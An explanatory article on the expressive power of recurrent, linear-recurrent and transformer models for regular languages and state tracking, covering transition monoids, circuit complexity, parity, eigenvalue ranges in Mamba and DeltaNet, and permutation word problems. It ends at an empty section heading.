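# How well recurrent, linear-recurrent and transformer models recognise regular languages and track state, and how to measure it

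## Finite automata, state tracking and the three kinds of model

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. One example is the set of binary strings that contain 101. The set of correctly nested bracket strings is not regular, because a machine would have to keep track of the nesting depth, which has no limit. The mathematician Stephen Kleene described regular languages in the 1950s while studying networks of idealised neurons.

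Language models have made the question practical again. Following the values of variables in a program, or the positions of pieces through a list of chess moves, means keeping a state up to date through a series of changes. Three families of model now do this kind of work: nonlinear recurrent networks, linear-recurrent models and transformers. They pass information along a sequence differently, so they differ in which regular languages they can recognise at all.

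### A machine with three states

A desk fan has three settings (off, low and high) and two controls. Pressing the button, written p, moves the fan from off to low, from low to high, and from high back to off. The reset switch, r, turns the fan off whatever its setting. The fan starts at off.

This is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA has a finite set of states, a start state, a finite alphabet (here p and r), a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. If off is the only accepting state, the machine's language is the set of strings of presses and resets that leave the fan off.

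In the string pprppp, the first two presses take the fan from off to low and then to high, r returns it to off, and the last three presses take it to low, high and off. It ends in an accepting state, so the string is in the language. Without the last p, the fan ends on high, so pprpp is not in the language. In general, a string is in the language when the number of presses since the last reset, or since the start if there was no reset, is a multiple of three.

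That run followed one state, but each symbol gives a next state for every state. For example, p sends off to low, low to high and high to off. Each symbol therefore defines a map from the set of states to itself. A longer string also defines a map, which we get by composing the maps of its symbols in order.

| String | From off | From low | From high |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | off | low | high |
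| p | low | high | off |
| pp | high | off | low |
| r | off | off | off |
| rp | low | low | low |
| rpp | high | high | high |

There are no others. The string ppp gives the same map as the empty string, pr the same map as r, and any string of a million symbols gives one of these six. Together with composition they form the machine's transition monoid. (A monoid is a set with an associative operation and a neutral element, here the map of the empty string. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. The map p has one, namely pp, but r has none, since nothing that happens after a reset can bring back the earlier setting.)

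*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) also constructs the monoid, but from the language alone, without a machine. It treats two strings as equivalent if replacing one with the other inside a longer string never changes whether the longer string is in the language. The language is regular exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings. For the fan, this gives the same six classes.

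So running the machine amounts to multiplying elements of a finite monoid. The word problem is to find the product of a sequence of such elements. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) define state tracking as computing the state that results from a starting state and a sequence of actions. They treat it as equivalent to the word problem, to recognising a regular language and to simulating a DFA.

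### Four levels of difficulty

Not all finite machines are equally hard to follow, and a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965 gives a way to sort them. It breaks every finite monoid into simple parts arranged in a cascade. In a cascade one machine reads the input, and the next machine reads the input together with the current state of the machine before it. Nothing flows back. (The algebraic name for the construction is the wreath product.)

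For the fan, one machine counts all presses modulo three and ignores resets. A second machine, a memory, stores the current count at each reset and otherwise keeps its value. The fan's setting is the current count minus the stored one, modulo three. On pprppp, the count runs 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 2, and the memory stores 2 at the reset. The difference at the end is 0, so the fan is off.

Krohn and Rhodes showed that two kinds of part are enough to build any finite automaton. One is the flip-flop, which stores one of two values and lets the input overwrite it. The other is the finite simple group, which does not break down into smaller groups. A commutative simple group is a counter modulo a prime. The smallest non-commutative one consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects.

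*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by the parts they need, and matches each level to a kind of assignment in a computer program. (StateBench, the benchmark in the same paper, has one tier of problems for each level.)

| Level | Parts | Program | Version of the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | write-once memories | `let x = 4` | no reset; the button stops at high |
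| Aperiodic | flip-flops | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | reset; the button stops at high |
| Soluble | flip-flops and counters modulo a prime | `x = x + 5` | the original fan |
| General finite | any | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | five settings; one button steps round them, another exchanges two |

Each level contains the ones above it in the table. A monoid M is r-trivial if xM = yM implies x = y, where xM is the set of all products xm with m in M. This means that once a running product leaves a value, it never returns to it. The fan without a reset is an example, because its setting can only go up.

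A monoid is aperiodic if for every element x there is some n with $x^n = x^{n+1}$. This means that once a string has been repeated often enough, repeating it again does not change the state. The state can return to an earlier value, but only by being overwritten. The languages at this level are also called star-free, because one can build them from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the "repeat any number of times" operation that regular expressions usually need.

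The original fan fails that test because the powers of p cycle forever. It is still soluble, since its parts are a counter and some memory. The swap in the last row needs a qualification. Swapping two variables back and forth is only a counter modulo two, and the permutations of three or four objects are also soluble, but those of five or more are not.

### How the models update

A nonlinear recurrent network (RNN) keeps a vector $h_t$, its hidden state, and changes it with every symbol $x_t$. In the simplest version

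$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The LSTM, the best-known network of this family, adds gates to the same scheme.

Such a network can simulate any DFA exactly. For the fan, it can use six units, one for each pair of a state and a symbol. The unit for (q, a) is 1 if the fan was in state q when a arrived, and 0 otherwise. Its new value is σ(s + x − 1), where σ(z) = max(0, z), s is the sum of the previous values of the units whose pair leads to q, and x is 1 if the new symbol is a and 0 otherwise. The values stay at exactly 0 or 1 however long the string is, so no error builds up. Training may not find such weights, however.

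A linear RNN drops σ from the path along the sequence:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

The transition matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ can depend on the input symbol in any nonlinear way, but the old state enters only through multiplication by $A$. Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) note in *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* that $A$ is typically diagonal. State-space models such as Mamba are of this type. Each entry of the state is then updated independently of the others, $h_{t,i} = a_i(x_t)\,h_{t-1,i} + b_i(x_t)$. The layer can overwrite an entry by setting $a_i$ to 0 and $b_i$ to the new value, or hold it by setting $a_i$ to 1 and $b_i$ to 0, but it cannot move the content of one entry into another. The model as a whole is not linear, because nonlinear functions act between the layers.

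Gated DeltaNet, a linear RNN that several recent language models use, has a richer transition matrix. Its state is a matrix S, and it works like a small store in which keys look up values:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

Here $k_t$ is a unit-length key vector, $v_t$ is the value to store under it, $q_t$ is the query used to read from the stored state, and $\alpha_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that decays the whole stored state. When $\beta_t = 1$ and $\alpha_t = 1$, the update replaces the value stored under $k_t$ with $v_t$.

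The range of β matters a great deal. The matrix $I - \beta k k^\top$ multiplies the direction of the key by 1 − β and leaves every direction at right angles to it alone; in other words its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Doubling the range to 2 lets 1 − β go down to −1. Merrill, Li and colleagues work through the case of the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, for which the matrix comes out as

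$$\beta = 1:\ \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The update averages two entries when β = 1, so their original values can't be recovered, and swaps them when β = 2. Every permutation is a product of such swaps, but a single step makes only one, and even the fan's button, which cycles through three settings, needs two. Even so, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* cites a proof by Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, that for every finite monoid some Gated DeltaNet with the wider range solves the word problem if a fixed prefix is added before the input.

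Transformers have no running state. In causal attention, position i computes a query $q_i$, compares it with the keys of all positions up to i, and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\tau)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_l/\tau)}$$

where τ is a fixed scale. The result of one update can feed into another only by going up a layer, and the number of layers is fixed. A transformer that followed the fan press by press would run out of layers after a few dozen symbols, so it needs a shortcut.

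The fan has one, which is the cascade described earlier. A count does not depend on the order of the presses, so attention can count the presses so far, find the last reset and fetch the count from there. Later layers then subtract and take the remainder modulo three. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* makes this precise for an idealised transformer whose attention averages evenly over the best-matching positions. Eight layers compute a running sum modulo any prime, one layer implements a flip-flop, and stacking such blocks covers every soluble monoid. An average over n positions turns a count into a fraction with denominator n, so the numbers need more precision as the string grows, and the construction assumes a number of bits proportional to log n.

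The advantage of attention is that it keeps everything, though this takes far more memory. For the configuration of Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, Merrill, Li and colleagues put the memory of one full attention layer at 512 MiB after 32,000 tokens, against about 1 MiB for a Gated DeltaNet layer at any length. A state of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily long list, so recurrent models do badly when they have to look up one item from far back. Hybrid models therefore mix both kinds of layer. Olmo Hybrid, a counterpart of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Its designers also describe a task that requires both kinds, in which the model must track five pointers into a long list of bits as they are swapped many times, then report the bit under the first pointer. A hybrid can express a solution, but a recurrent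 model with a bounded state cannot, and neither can a transformer if a standard conjecture about circuits holds.

### Why linear updates train in parallel

Training a language model means running it over very long sequences on hardware that is fast only when it does many computations in parallel. A nonlinear RNN uses this hardware poorly because it must compute $h_{999}$ before $h_{1000}$.

With a linear update nobody has to wait. Applying $(A_1, b_1)$ and then $(A_2, b_2)$ gives

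$$A_2(A_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

which is again a matrix and a vector, of the same size as before. One can work this out without knowing h. So combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on: 1,024 updates take ten rounds, and the work within a round can all happen at the same time. (A variant of the scheme also delivers every intermediate state.) *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) presented linear recurrence on these grounds as a building block to set beside matrix multiplication and convolution, the two operations that had made deep learning fast.

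The same trick works for the fan. Composing any two of its six maps gives one of the six, so one person could work out the map for the first half of a string while another worked out the map for the second half. A nonlinear RNN cannot do this because σ(W₂σ(W₁h + …) + …) does not simplify to a shorter expression, so the composite of a thousand steps is as long to write down as the steps themselves.

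The pairing also requires multiplying matrices, which takes on the order of d³ operations for two full d × d matrices but only d for two diagonal ones. This is much of the reason why designers began with diagonal matrices and why Gated DeltaNet differs from them only by a rank-one term (a column times a row).

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better method could parallelise nonlinear RNNs as well. They show that nonlinear RNNs can solve problems that are complete for L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. If the precision of the numbers may grow polynomially with the input, they can also solve problems complete for P, the class solvable in polynomial time. Every problem in a class reduces to its complete problems, so a fast parallel method for these RNNs would give fast parallel algorithms for all of P, which few theorists expect to exist. Linear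 RNNs stay in classes much closer to those of transformers.

Some models fall between linear-recurrent models and ordinary RNNs. Schöne and colleagues feed the output of a linear-recurrent model back into it until it reaches a fixed point, which makes the step from one state to the next nonlinear. On a word problem of 256 elements, about a tenth of which were non-trivial permutations of the hard kind, as few as eight passes in training were enough. Each pass runs in parallel over the whole sequence, whereas an ordinary RNN needs 256 sequential steps.

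### Circuits, and what nobody has proved

Theorists measure this sort of parallelism with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Each input length has its own circuit, whose size may grow only polynomially with that length. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, and it represents the time a perfectly parallel computer would take.

AC⁰ circuits have constant depth at any input length and use NOT, AND and OR gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. AC⁰ is contained in TC⁰, which is contained in NC¹.

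Every regular language is in NC¹, by the pairing trick: combining two maps from a finite table takes a small fixed circuit, and a tree of them has logarithmic depth. The word problems of aperiodic monoids, r-trivial ones included, are already in AC⁰. Those with a counter in them are not, because AC⁰ circuits cannot count modulo two, as theorists proved in the early 1980s. Soluble monoids fit into TC⁰. (All this concerns word problems, in which some symbol may leave the state alone. The language of all strings of even length is periodic too, but a circuit has a fixed number of inputs and gets the answer for free.)

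The word problems of the remaining monoids, the non-soluble ones, are complete for NC¹, so a TC⁰ circuit family for any one of them would make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal. Nearly everyone in the field believes the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

Transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision lie in TC⁰, as do Mamba and other early linear RNNs. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, none of these models can track general finite state over unlimited lengths, and the regular languages that the idealised transformer above can recognise are exactly the soluble ones. The argument fails if the two classes are equal. The limit applies only to a single pass through the network. As Schöne and colleagues point out, a model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) can do more computation on a harder input.

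In November 2026 Anthropic released a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in complexity theory so far, but added that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Those include TC⁰ and NC¹, so the proof does not settle the conjecture that they differ.

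### Expressing, learning, and holding up on longer inputs

"Transformers can't track state" may mean any of several things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that an architecture cannot recognise a language may mean that no setting of its weights gives the right answer on every string of every length. Only a proof can establish this, and the proof depends on the arithmetic it assumes the network uses. Nowak and colleagues took diagonal state-space models with non-negative multipliers and changed only the arithmetic. The models cannot count modulo any even number with floating-point numbers, but they can count modulo every even number with unsigned integers. Anyone quoting a theorem about what an architecture can express should also state the arithmetic it assumes.

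Or it may be a claim about learning, that training does not find weights that work, even on strings like those in the training set. Whether it does depends on the data, the optimiser and the size of the model. A model can learn a task up to some length even if it cannot express a solution for all lengths, because it can use a method that fails on longer strings. Schöne and colleagues found that Mamba2 needed at least 16 layers to learn to multiply 32 permutations of five objects, and more layers for longer sequences. The 16-layer model failed on sequences longer than 32, so its high accuracy at length 32 was not evidence of a general solution.

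The remaining claim is about length generalisation, which means staying accurate on inputs longer than any in training. A model can fail at this even when its architecture can provably express a general solution. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* trained models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can express every finite state-tracking problem. It learned the general finite level perfectly at the training lengths, but its accuracy fell at roughly ten times those lengths. Transformers without position information mastered write-once variables, the easiest level, but got worse as soon as the inputs exceeded the training range. Softmax attention can express that level even with fixed precision, so the failure here comes from the solution that training found rather than a limit of the architecture.

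The fan example shows how a solution can work only up to some length. Suppose a transformer estimates the number of presses from their share of all symbols. In a string of 300 symbols, 100 and 101 presses give shares that differ by 1/300. In a string of 30,000 symbols, one extra press changes the share by only 1/30,000. If the number format has steps of 1/512 in that range, the method works at length 300 but fails at length 30,000, and tests at length 300 would not reveal the failure.

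Long test strings are not enough either. If p and r are equally likely, the fan ends at off 4 times in 7, so a model that accepts everything scores 57 per cent. A model that uses only the last ten symbols can work out the final state unless none of them is a reset, which happens once in 1,024 strings. It would score above 99.9 per cent on random strings of 64,000 symbols without tracking state over more than ten. If only one symbol in a thousand is a reset, the last ten symbols are not enough to determine the answer about 99 times in 100.

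## Parity: telling odd from even

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. The simplest machine that counts tracks parity with two states. It switches state only when it reads a 1, so its current state shows the parity of the string so far. It works like the fan, but with two settings instead of three and no reset switch, and it belongs to the soluble level of the hierarchy.

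A linear RNN can track parity with a single number. The state starts at 1, and the model multiplies it by −1 at every 1 and by 1 at every 0:

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad a(0)=1,\quad a(1)=-1,\quad h_0=1$$

On the string 1101, the state takes the values −1, 1, 1, −1. It ends negative, so the number of 1s is odd. The state only takes two values, so it needs no extra digits on longer strings and no error builds up.

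Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, described this kind of solution and found that no state-space model they surveyed could use it. In Mamba and the other models whose multipliers depend on the symbol, an exponential or sigmoid function produces the multiplier, so it is never negative. Some others, such as S4, apply the same multiplier to every symbol, so they cannot flip the sign on a 1 and keep it on a 0.

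### What a non-negative multiplier does

Suppose the string consists only of 1s. Every step is then the same, $h \mapsto ah + b$, and each change in the state is $a$ times the change before it:

$$h_{k+1}-h_k = a\,(h_k-h_{k-1})$$

If $a$ is not negative, a state that has gone up can never come down, but parity has to alternate. With $a=-1$, the change in the state switches sign at every step.

If $a = \tfrac12$ and $b = 1$, the state starts at 0 and goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 as it approaches 2. From the twelfth symbol on, it rounds to 2.000 at three decimal places, so no readout working at that precision can tell odd from even.

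With $a = 1$ the state counts the 1s (0, 1, 2, 3) instead of settling. Sarrof and colleagues allow the state unlimited digits before the decimal point, so it can hold any count. The count determines the parity, but the layer normalises what it reads from the state (divides it by its overall size), which makes counts of 1,000 and 1,001 come out almost the same. Sarrof and colleagues prove that on a string of 1s the layer's output converges in every case. The next layer's input then almost stops changing, so its output converges too. Therefore no stack of such layers, Mamba included, recognises parity at every length.

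They also show that when these models use non-negative multipliers that depend on the input, the regular languages they can recognise are exactly the star-free ones. An algorithm can decide whether a given automaton's language is star-free, so one can find out in advance whether such a model can solve a tracking problem.

### Doubling β

That proof covers diagonal transition matrices, but DeltaNet (Gated DeltaNet without the gate α) has a matrix that mixes the entries of the state. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to all finite-precision linear RNNs. Such a model can solve parity at every length only if some transition matrix in some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. In the proof, each entry of the kth power of the matrix for the symbol 1 is a sum of terms of the form $\lambda^k$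 times a polynomial in k, where λ is an eigenvalue. If every λ is real and non-negative, each such sum eventually rounds to the same number at every step. DeltaNet's eigenvalues are all real and non-negative when β is between 0 and 1, so it cannot solve parity at every length.

The remedy is the doubling of β described earlier, which takes one line of code:

$$I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$$

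For Mamba, the corresponding change replaces each multiplier $s$ with $2s-1$. Neither change adds computation, and neither makes the state blow up, because all eigenvalues stay between −1 and 1.

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. Besides parity, they used modular arithmetic without brackets. Their example is 2 − 3 − 3 × 2, which equals 3 modulo 5. Each score is the best of three training runs, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

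| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear RNN) | – | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Both linear models score no better than chance on parity without the change, but with it they learn weights that give a perfect score on strings up to six times as long as those in training.

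Mamba2 and several other diagonal models multiply long runs of gates by adding their logarithms, which improves accuracy but doesn't work with the negative gates that the wider range allows. Grazzi and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Training stayed stable with the wider range, and DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better than the original version did, but Mamba predicted them worse. Olmo Hybrid uses the wider range in its Gated DeltaNet layers.

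### Counting modulo three

Allowing a multiplier of −1 helped Mamba little on modular arithmetic, because −1 only helps with counting modulo 2. Counting modulo 3 needs a cycle of three values. Repeatedly multiplying a state by a real number makes it converge, diverge or alternate, so at limited precision it ends up cycling through at most two values.

In two dimensions a cycle of three is easy, because three turns of 120 degrees make a full circle. The point (1, 0) goes to (−½, √3/2), then to (−½, −√3/2), then back to (1, 0). The remaining problem is to build the turn from matrices that DeltaNet can produce. With the wider range it can produce reflections: $I - 2kk^\top$ reflects the plane in the line at right angles to $k$. Reflecting in one line and then in a second line turns the plane by twice the angle between them, so the two lines have to be 60 degrees apart. Take $k_1 = (0, 1)$, which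 reflects in the horizontal axis, and then $k_2 = (-\sqrt3/2,\ 1/2)$, which reflects in the line at 60 degrees:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt] \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}}_{I-2k_2k_2^\top}\ \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\[2pt] 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}}_{I-2k_1k_1^\top} \;=\; \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt] \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

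The right-hand side is the rotation by 120 degrees. Its eigenvalues are the complex numbers $-\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$, whose cubes are 1.

Real triangular matrices (those with only zeros on one side of the diagonal), including diagonal ones, cannot produce a cycle of three. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. Multiplying two triangular matrices with zeros on the same side gives another triangular matrix, whose diagonal entries are the products of the old ones. So if the entries are real, every such product has real eigenvalues. A cycle of three needs an eigenvalue other than 1 whose cube is 1, and no real number satisfies this.

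Adding layers allows longer periods, but only powers of two, so never three. On a string of 1s, the first layer ends up with a period of one or two. If it is two, the second layer's input alternates between two values, and taking its steps two at a time again gives a fixed triangular matrix, so its period is at most four. Further layers can reach eight, sixteen and so on. This is why Grazzi and colleagues' second theorem covers every modulus that is not a power of two. They prove that to count with such a modulus, a linear RNN needs some product of its transition matrices to have an eigenvalue that is not real.

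DeltaNet makes only one reflection per symbol, and a single reflection has real eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for addition modulo any number. For the fan's button, the first layer can track whether the number of presses is odd or even, and the second can then reflect in one line on odd presses and in another on even ones. Every two presses amount to a rotation. DeltaNet's jump to 0.971 on modular arithmetic, where Mamba reached only 0.241, fits this account. (Longer products of reflections can carry out larger permutations, at a higher cost per step.)

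The number √3/2 has no exact floating-point form, so a real network would turn by slightly more or less than 120 degrees each time. Grazzi and colleagues avoid this error in their positive theorems by assuming a number format that contains every value the construction uses.

### Why transformers have trouble with parity

Eigenvalues don't explain the transformer's result of 0.022, because a transformer has no recurrent state to multiply. The idealised transformer described earlier computes a sum modulo any prime in eight layers, and parity is a sum modulo 2.

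Parity is hard for transformers because changing any one bit of a string changes its parity, while attention takes averages in which one symbol out of n typically has a weight of about 1/n. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that self-attention cannot model periodic regular languages unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input length. In a transformer without layer normalisation, changing one bit moves the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n. An odd string and an even string can differ in a single bit, so their outputs get closer as strings get longer. The model's confidence falls, and its loss approaches one bit per string, the same as assigning each answer a probability of one half.

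A model can still answer correctly when its confidence is low. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They then used layer normalisation, which can magnify small differences, to bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Transformers with layer normalisation, which nearly all transformers have, can therefore express parity. However, Chiang and Cholak also found that gradient descent did not arrive at such a solution in practice.

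*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the gap between what transformers can express and what they learn in terms of average sensitivity. This is the number of positions in a string at which changing the bit would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, grows like √n for majority (are there more 1s than 0s?), and is 1 for identifying the first bit. For strings of 101 bits, the values are 101, about 8 and 1. Transformers learn majority and first-bit identification well.

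A transformer with fixed weights can compute parity on ever longer strings only if the mean squared magnification of differences by layer normalisation grows roughly as √n or faster. But layer normalisation also magnifies errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if the model is wide enough for its depth, even a tiny random change to the weights ruins a parity transformer's outputs on sufficiently long strings. With outputs of +1 and −1, the mean squared change in output is close to 1 or more, and replacing every output with 0 would give 1. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow dip in the loss surface, which training seldom finds. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on longer inputs, the loss surface around the solution got steeper for parity but hardly changed for majority.

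A recurrent network avoids the problem because each update combines the old state with one new symbol. A transformer can do something similar if it writes down the running parity after each symbol. The result about narrow dips does not apply to a transformer with this scratchpad.

Problems other than parity are also highly sensitive. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a theorem that a word problem's sensitivity grows at least in proportion to the input length n if its monoid is periodic, and more slowly if it is aperiodic. A counter anywhere in the machine therefore makes the problem highly sensitive.

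### Parity from rounding errors

The theorem about linear RNNs looks solid, but it has a counterexample. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs a Gated DeltaNet with no negative eigenvalues that recognises (aa)*, the strings of an even number of a's. It sets β = 1 and uses the key $k = (-3, 4)/5$. At every a, the transition matrix $A$ then takes a state $(x, y)$ to

$$\left(\frac{16x+12y}{25},\ \frac{12x+9y}{25}\right)$$

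The eigenvalues are 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic this matrix moves a state once and then never again: in units of 1/25, it takes (9, 8) to (9.6, 7.2), which stays where it is. Now suppose that the number format holds only multiples of 1/25, and that the model rounds each product to the nearest one before adding. In the same units,

$$(9,\,8)\ \to\ (6+4,\ 4+3) = (10,\,7), \qquad (10,\,7)\ \to\ (6+3,\ 5+3) = (9,\,8)$$

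The first product, for example, is 16 × 9/25 = 5.76, which rounds to 6. The state oscillates around the value it should have settled on, and the difference between its entries is 1 after an even number of a's and 3 after an odd number. The paper gives a second version that works with ordinary rounding to two decimal places.

The proof by Grazzi and colleagues is correct, but it makes the simplifying assumption that the model multiplies its transition matrices exactly and rounds only the result, so rounding errors never affect later steps. In the counterexample, the model rounds its state at every step, and each error enters the next step's calculation. Because rounding is nonlinear, such a model is no longer quite a linear RNN.

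However, the construction fails if the model adds the two products first and rounds the sum, because (9, 8) then goes to (10, 7) and stays there. The same happens if the model computes $h - k(k^\top h)$ instead of multiplying by A. Nowak and colleagues note that standard fixed-point and integer implementations typically add such products in a wider register before rounding, which is the order that fails.

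In the same benchmark paper, Gated DeltaNets with non-negative eigenvalues were trained on the soluble tasks, which involve modular increments, and stayed accurate at up to 64,000 updates. Yet DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues had scored 0.017 on parity. This contrast is puzzling, though the experiments differ in task and model. Nobody has shown that the successful networks use rounding.

Even exact arithmetic leaves a gap once the matrices are more general than DeltaNet's. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives an example with one matrix for the symbol a and one for b, which act on a state $(x, y)$ as follows:

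$$\text{a}:\ (x,y)\mapsto(x+y,\ y),\qquad \text{b}:\ (x,y)\mapsto(x,\ y-x),\qquad \text{a then b}:\ (x,y)\mapsto(x+y,\ -x)$$

The matrices for a and b have no eigenvalue other than 1, but the sixth power of their product is the identity, so reading ab six times returns the state to its starting value. A linear RNN with these matrices recognises (abab)*, an even number of repetitions of ab. This shows that "no counting without negative or complex eigenvalues" is too broad a reading of the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues. It does not contradict the theorem itself, whose proof relies on repeating a single symbol. Both matrices stretch some vectors. Designers of language models avoid this because it can make the state grow out of control, and DeltaNet's matrices, for example, never stretch a vector.

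### The same model in another number format

For diagonal models, Nowak and colleagues also prove the impossibility without assuming exact products. Each entry of the state evolves by itself, as $z \mapsto \mathrm{round}(\mathrm{round}(az) + b)$. If $a$ is not negative, multiplying by $a$, adding $b$ and rounding all preserve order, so if $y \le z$ before the step, the same holds after it. Repeating such a map over a finite set of numbers cannot produce a cycle, because a state that has gone up can't come down. This extends the earlier argument about non-negative multipliers to include rounding at every step. It holds for floating-point numbers if the order of operations is fixed and no invalid results occur. The rounding trick needs two entries that mix, so Mamba cannot use it.

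The proof fails if the numbers wrap around. In unsigned 4-bit arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 15, and 16 becomes 0. Suppose the model leaves its state unchanged when it reads a 0 and adds 8 when it reads a 1, with a multiplier of 1 in both cases. If the state starts at 15, the first 1 takes it to 23, which wraps to 7, and the second 1 takes it back to 15. Nowak and colleagues compute parity this way with a diagonal model that has no negative multipliers. Adding 1 instead of 8 makes the model count 1s modulo 16.

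They claim in their abstract that this arithmetic works for every even modulus, but their proofs cover only powers of two. They also show that no diagonal model with real multipliers can count modulo 3, in floating point or in wrapping integers, whatever the signs of its multipliers. Such a model therefore can't count modulo 6 either, because a counter modulo 6 also gives the count modulo 3. Machine-learning systems that use integers often clamp rather than wrap, so if the maximum is 15, 15 + 8 gives 15. Clamping preserves order, so the models again can't compute parity.

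Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, show that state-space models with fixed-width numbers recognise only regular languages. Unbounded precision, which can grow with the input, lets them count without limit and recognise some languages that are not regular.

The original theorem holds for Mamba and its diagonal relatives in floating point, the format these models usually run in. It also holds for DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues as long as the products are exact. Grazzi and colleagues show that every eigenvalue of such a product is either 1 or smaller than 1 in size, so any cycle dies away. With rounding inside the loop, the theorem is false in general, and how much a Gated DeltaNet can gain from rounding is an open question. Multiplying by −1 is exact in floating point, so a model with the wider eigenvalue range can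 track parity without relying on rounding errors.

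## Composing permutations of five objects

Parity follows one switch with two positions. The standard test for the hardest level of the hierarchy follows five objects as they change places. Put balls A to E in a row of five boxes and swap the contents of two boxes at a time:

| Boxes swapped | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
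| 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| 1 and 5 | A | D | E | B | C |

After four swaps, A is back where it began, B and D have changed places, and so have C and E. The order matters, because doing the first two swaps in the opposite order gives EBADC instead of CBEDA.

The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S5. In the S5 word problem, each input symbol represents one of these permutations, and the model must output the permutation that has the same effect as the whole sequence. A random guess is right once in 120 times on average. The group A5 contains the 60 even permutations, which take an even number of swaps. An automaton that tracks the position of only one object needs just five states, but its transition monoid is still all of S5.

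In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show that tracking pieces in a chess game can require composing permutations of five objects. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Any list of permutations can be written as a list of legal moves like these (ignoring draws by repetition), so a program that can always tell where the rook ends up can also solve the word problem. This works when the notation gives only the start and target squares. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier.

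### Why five objects and not four

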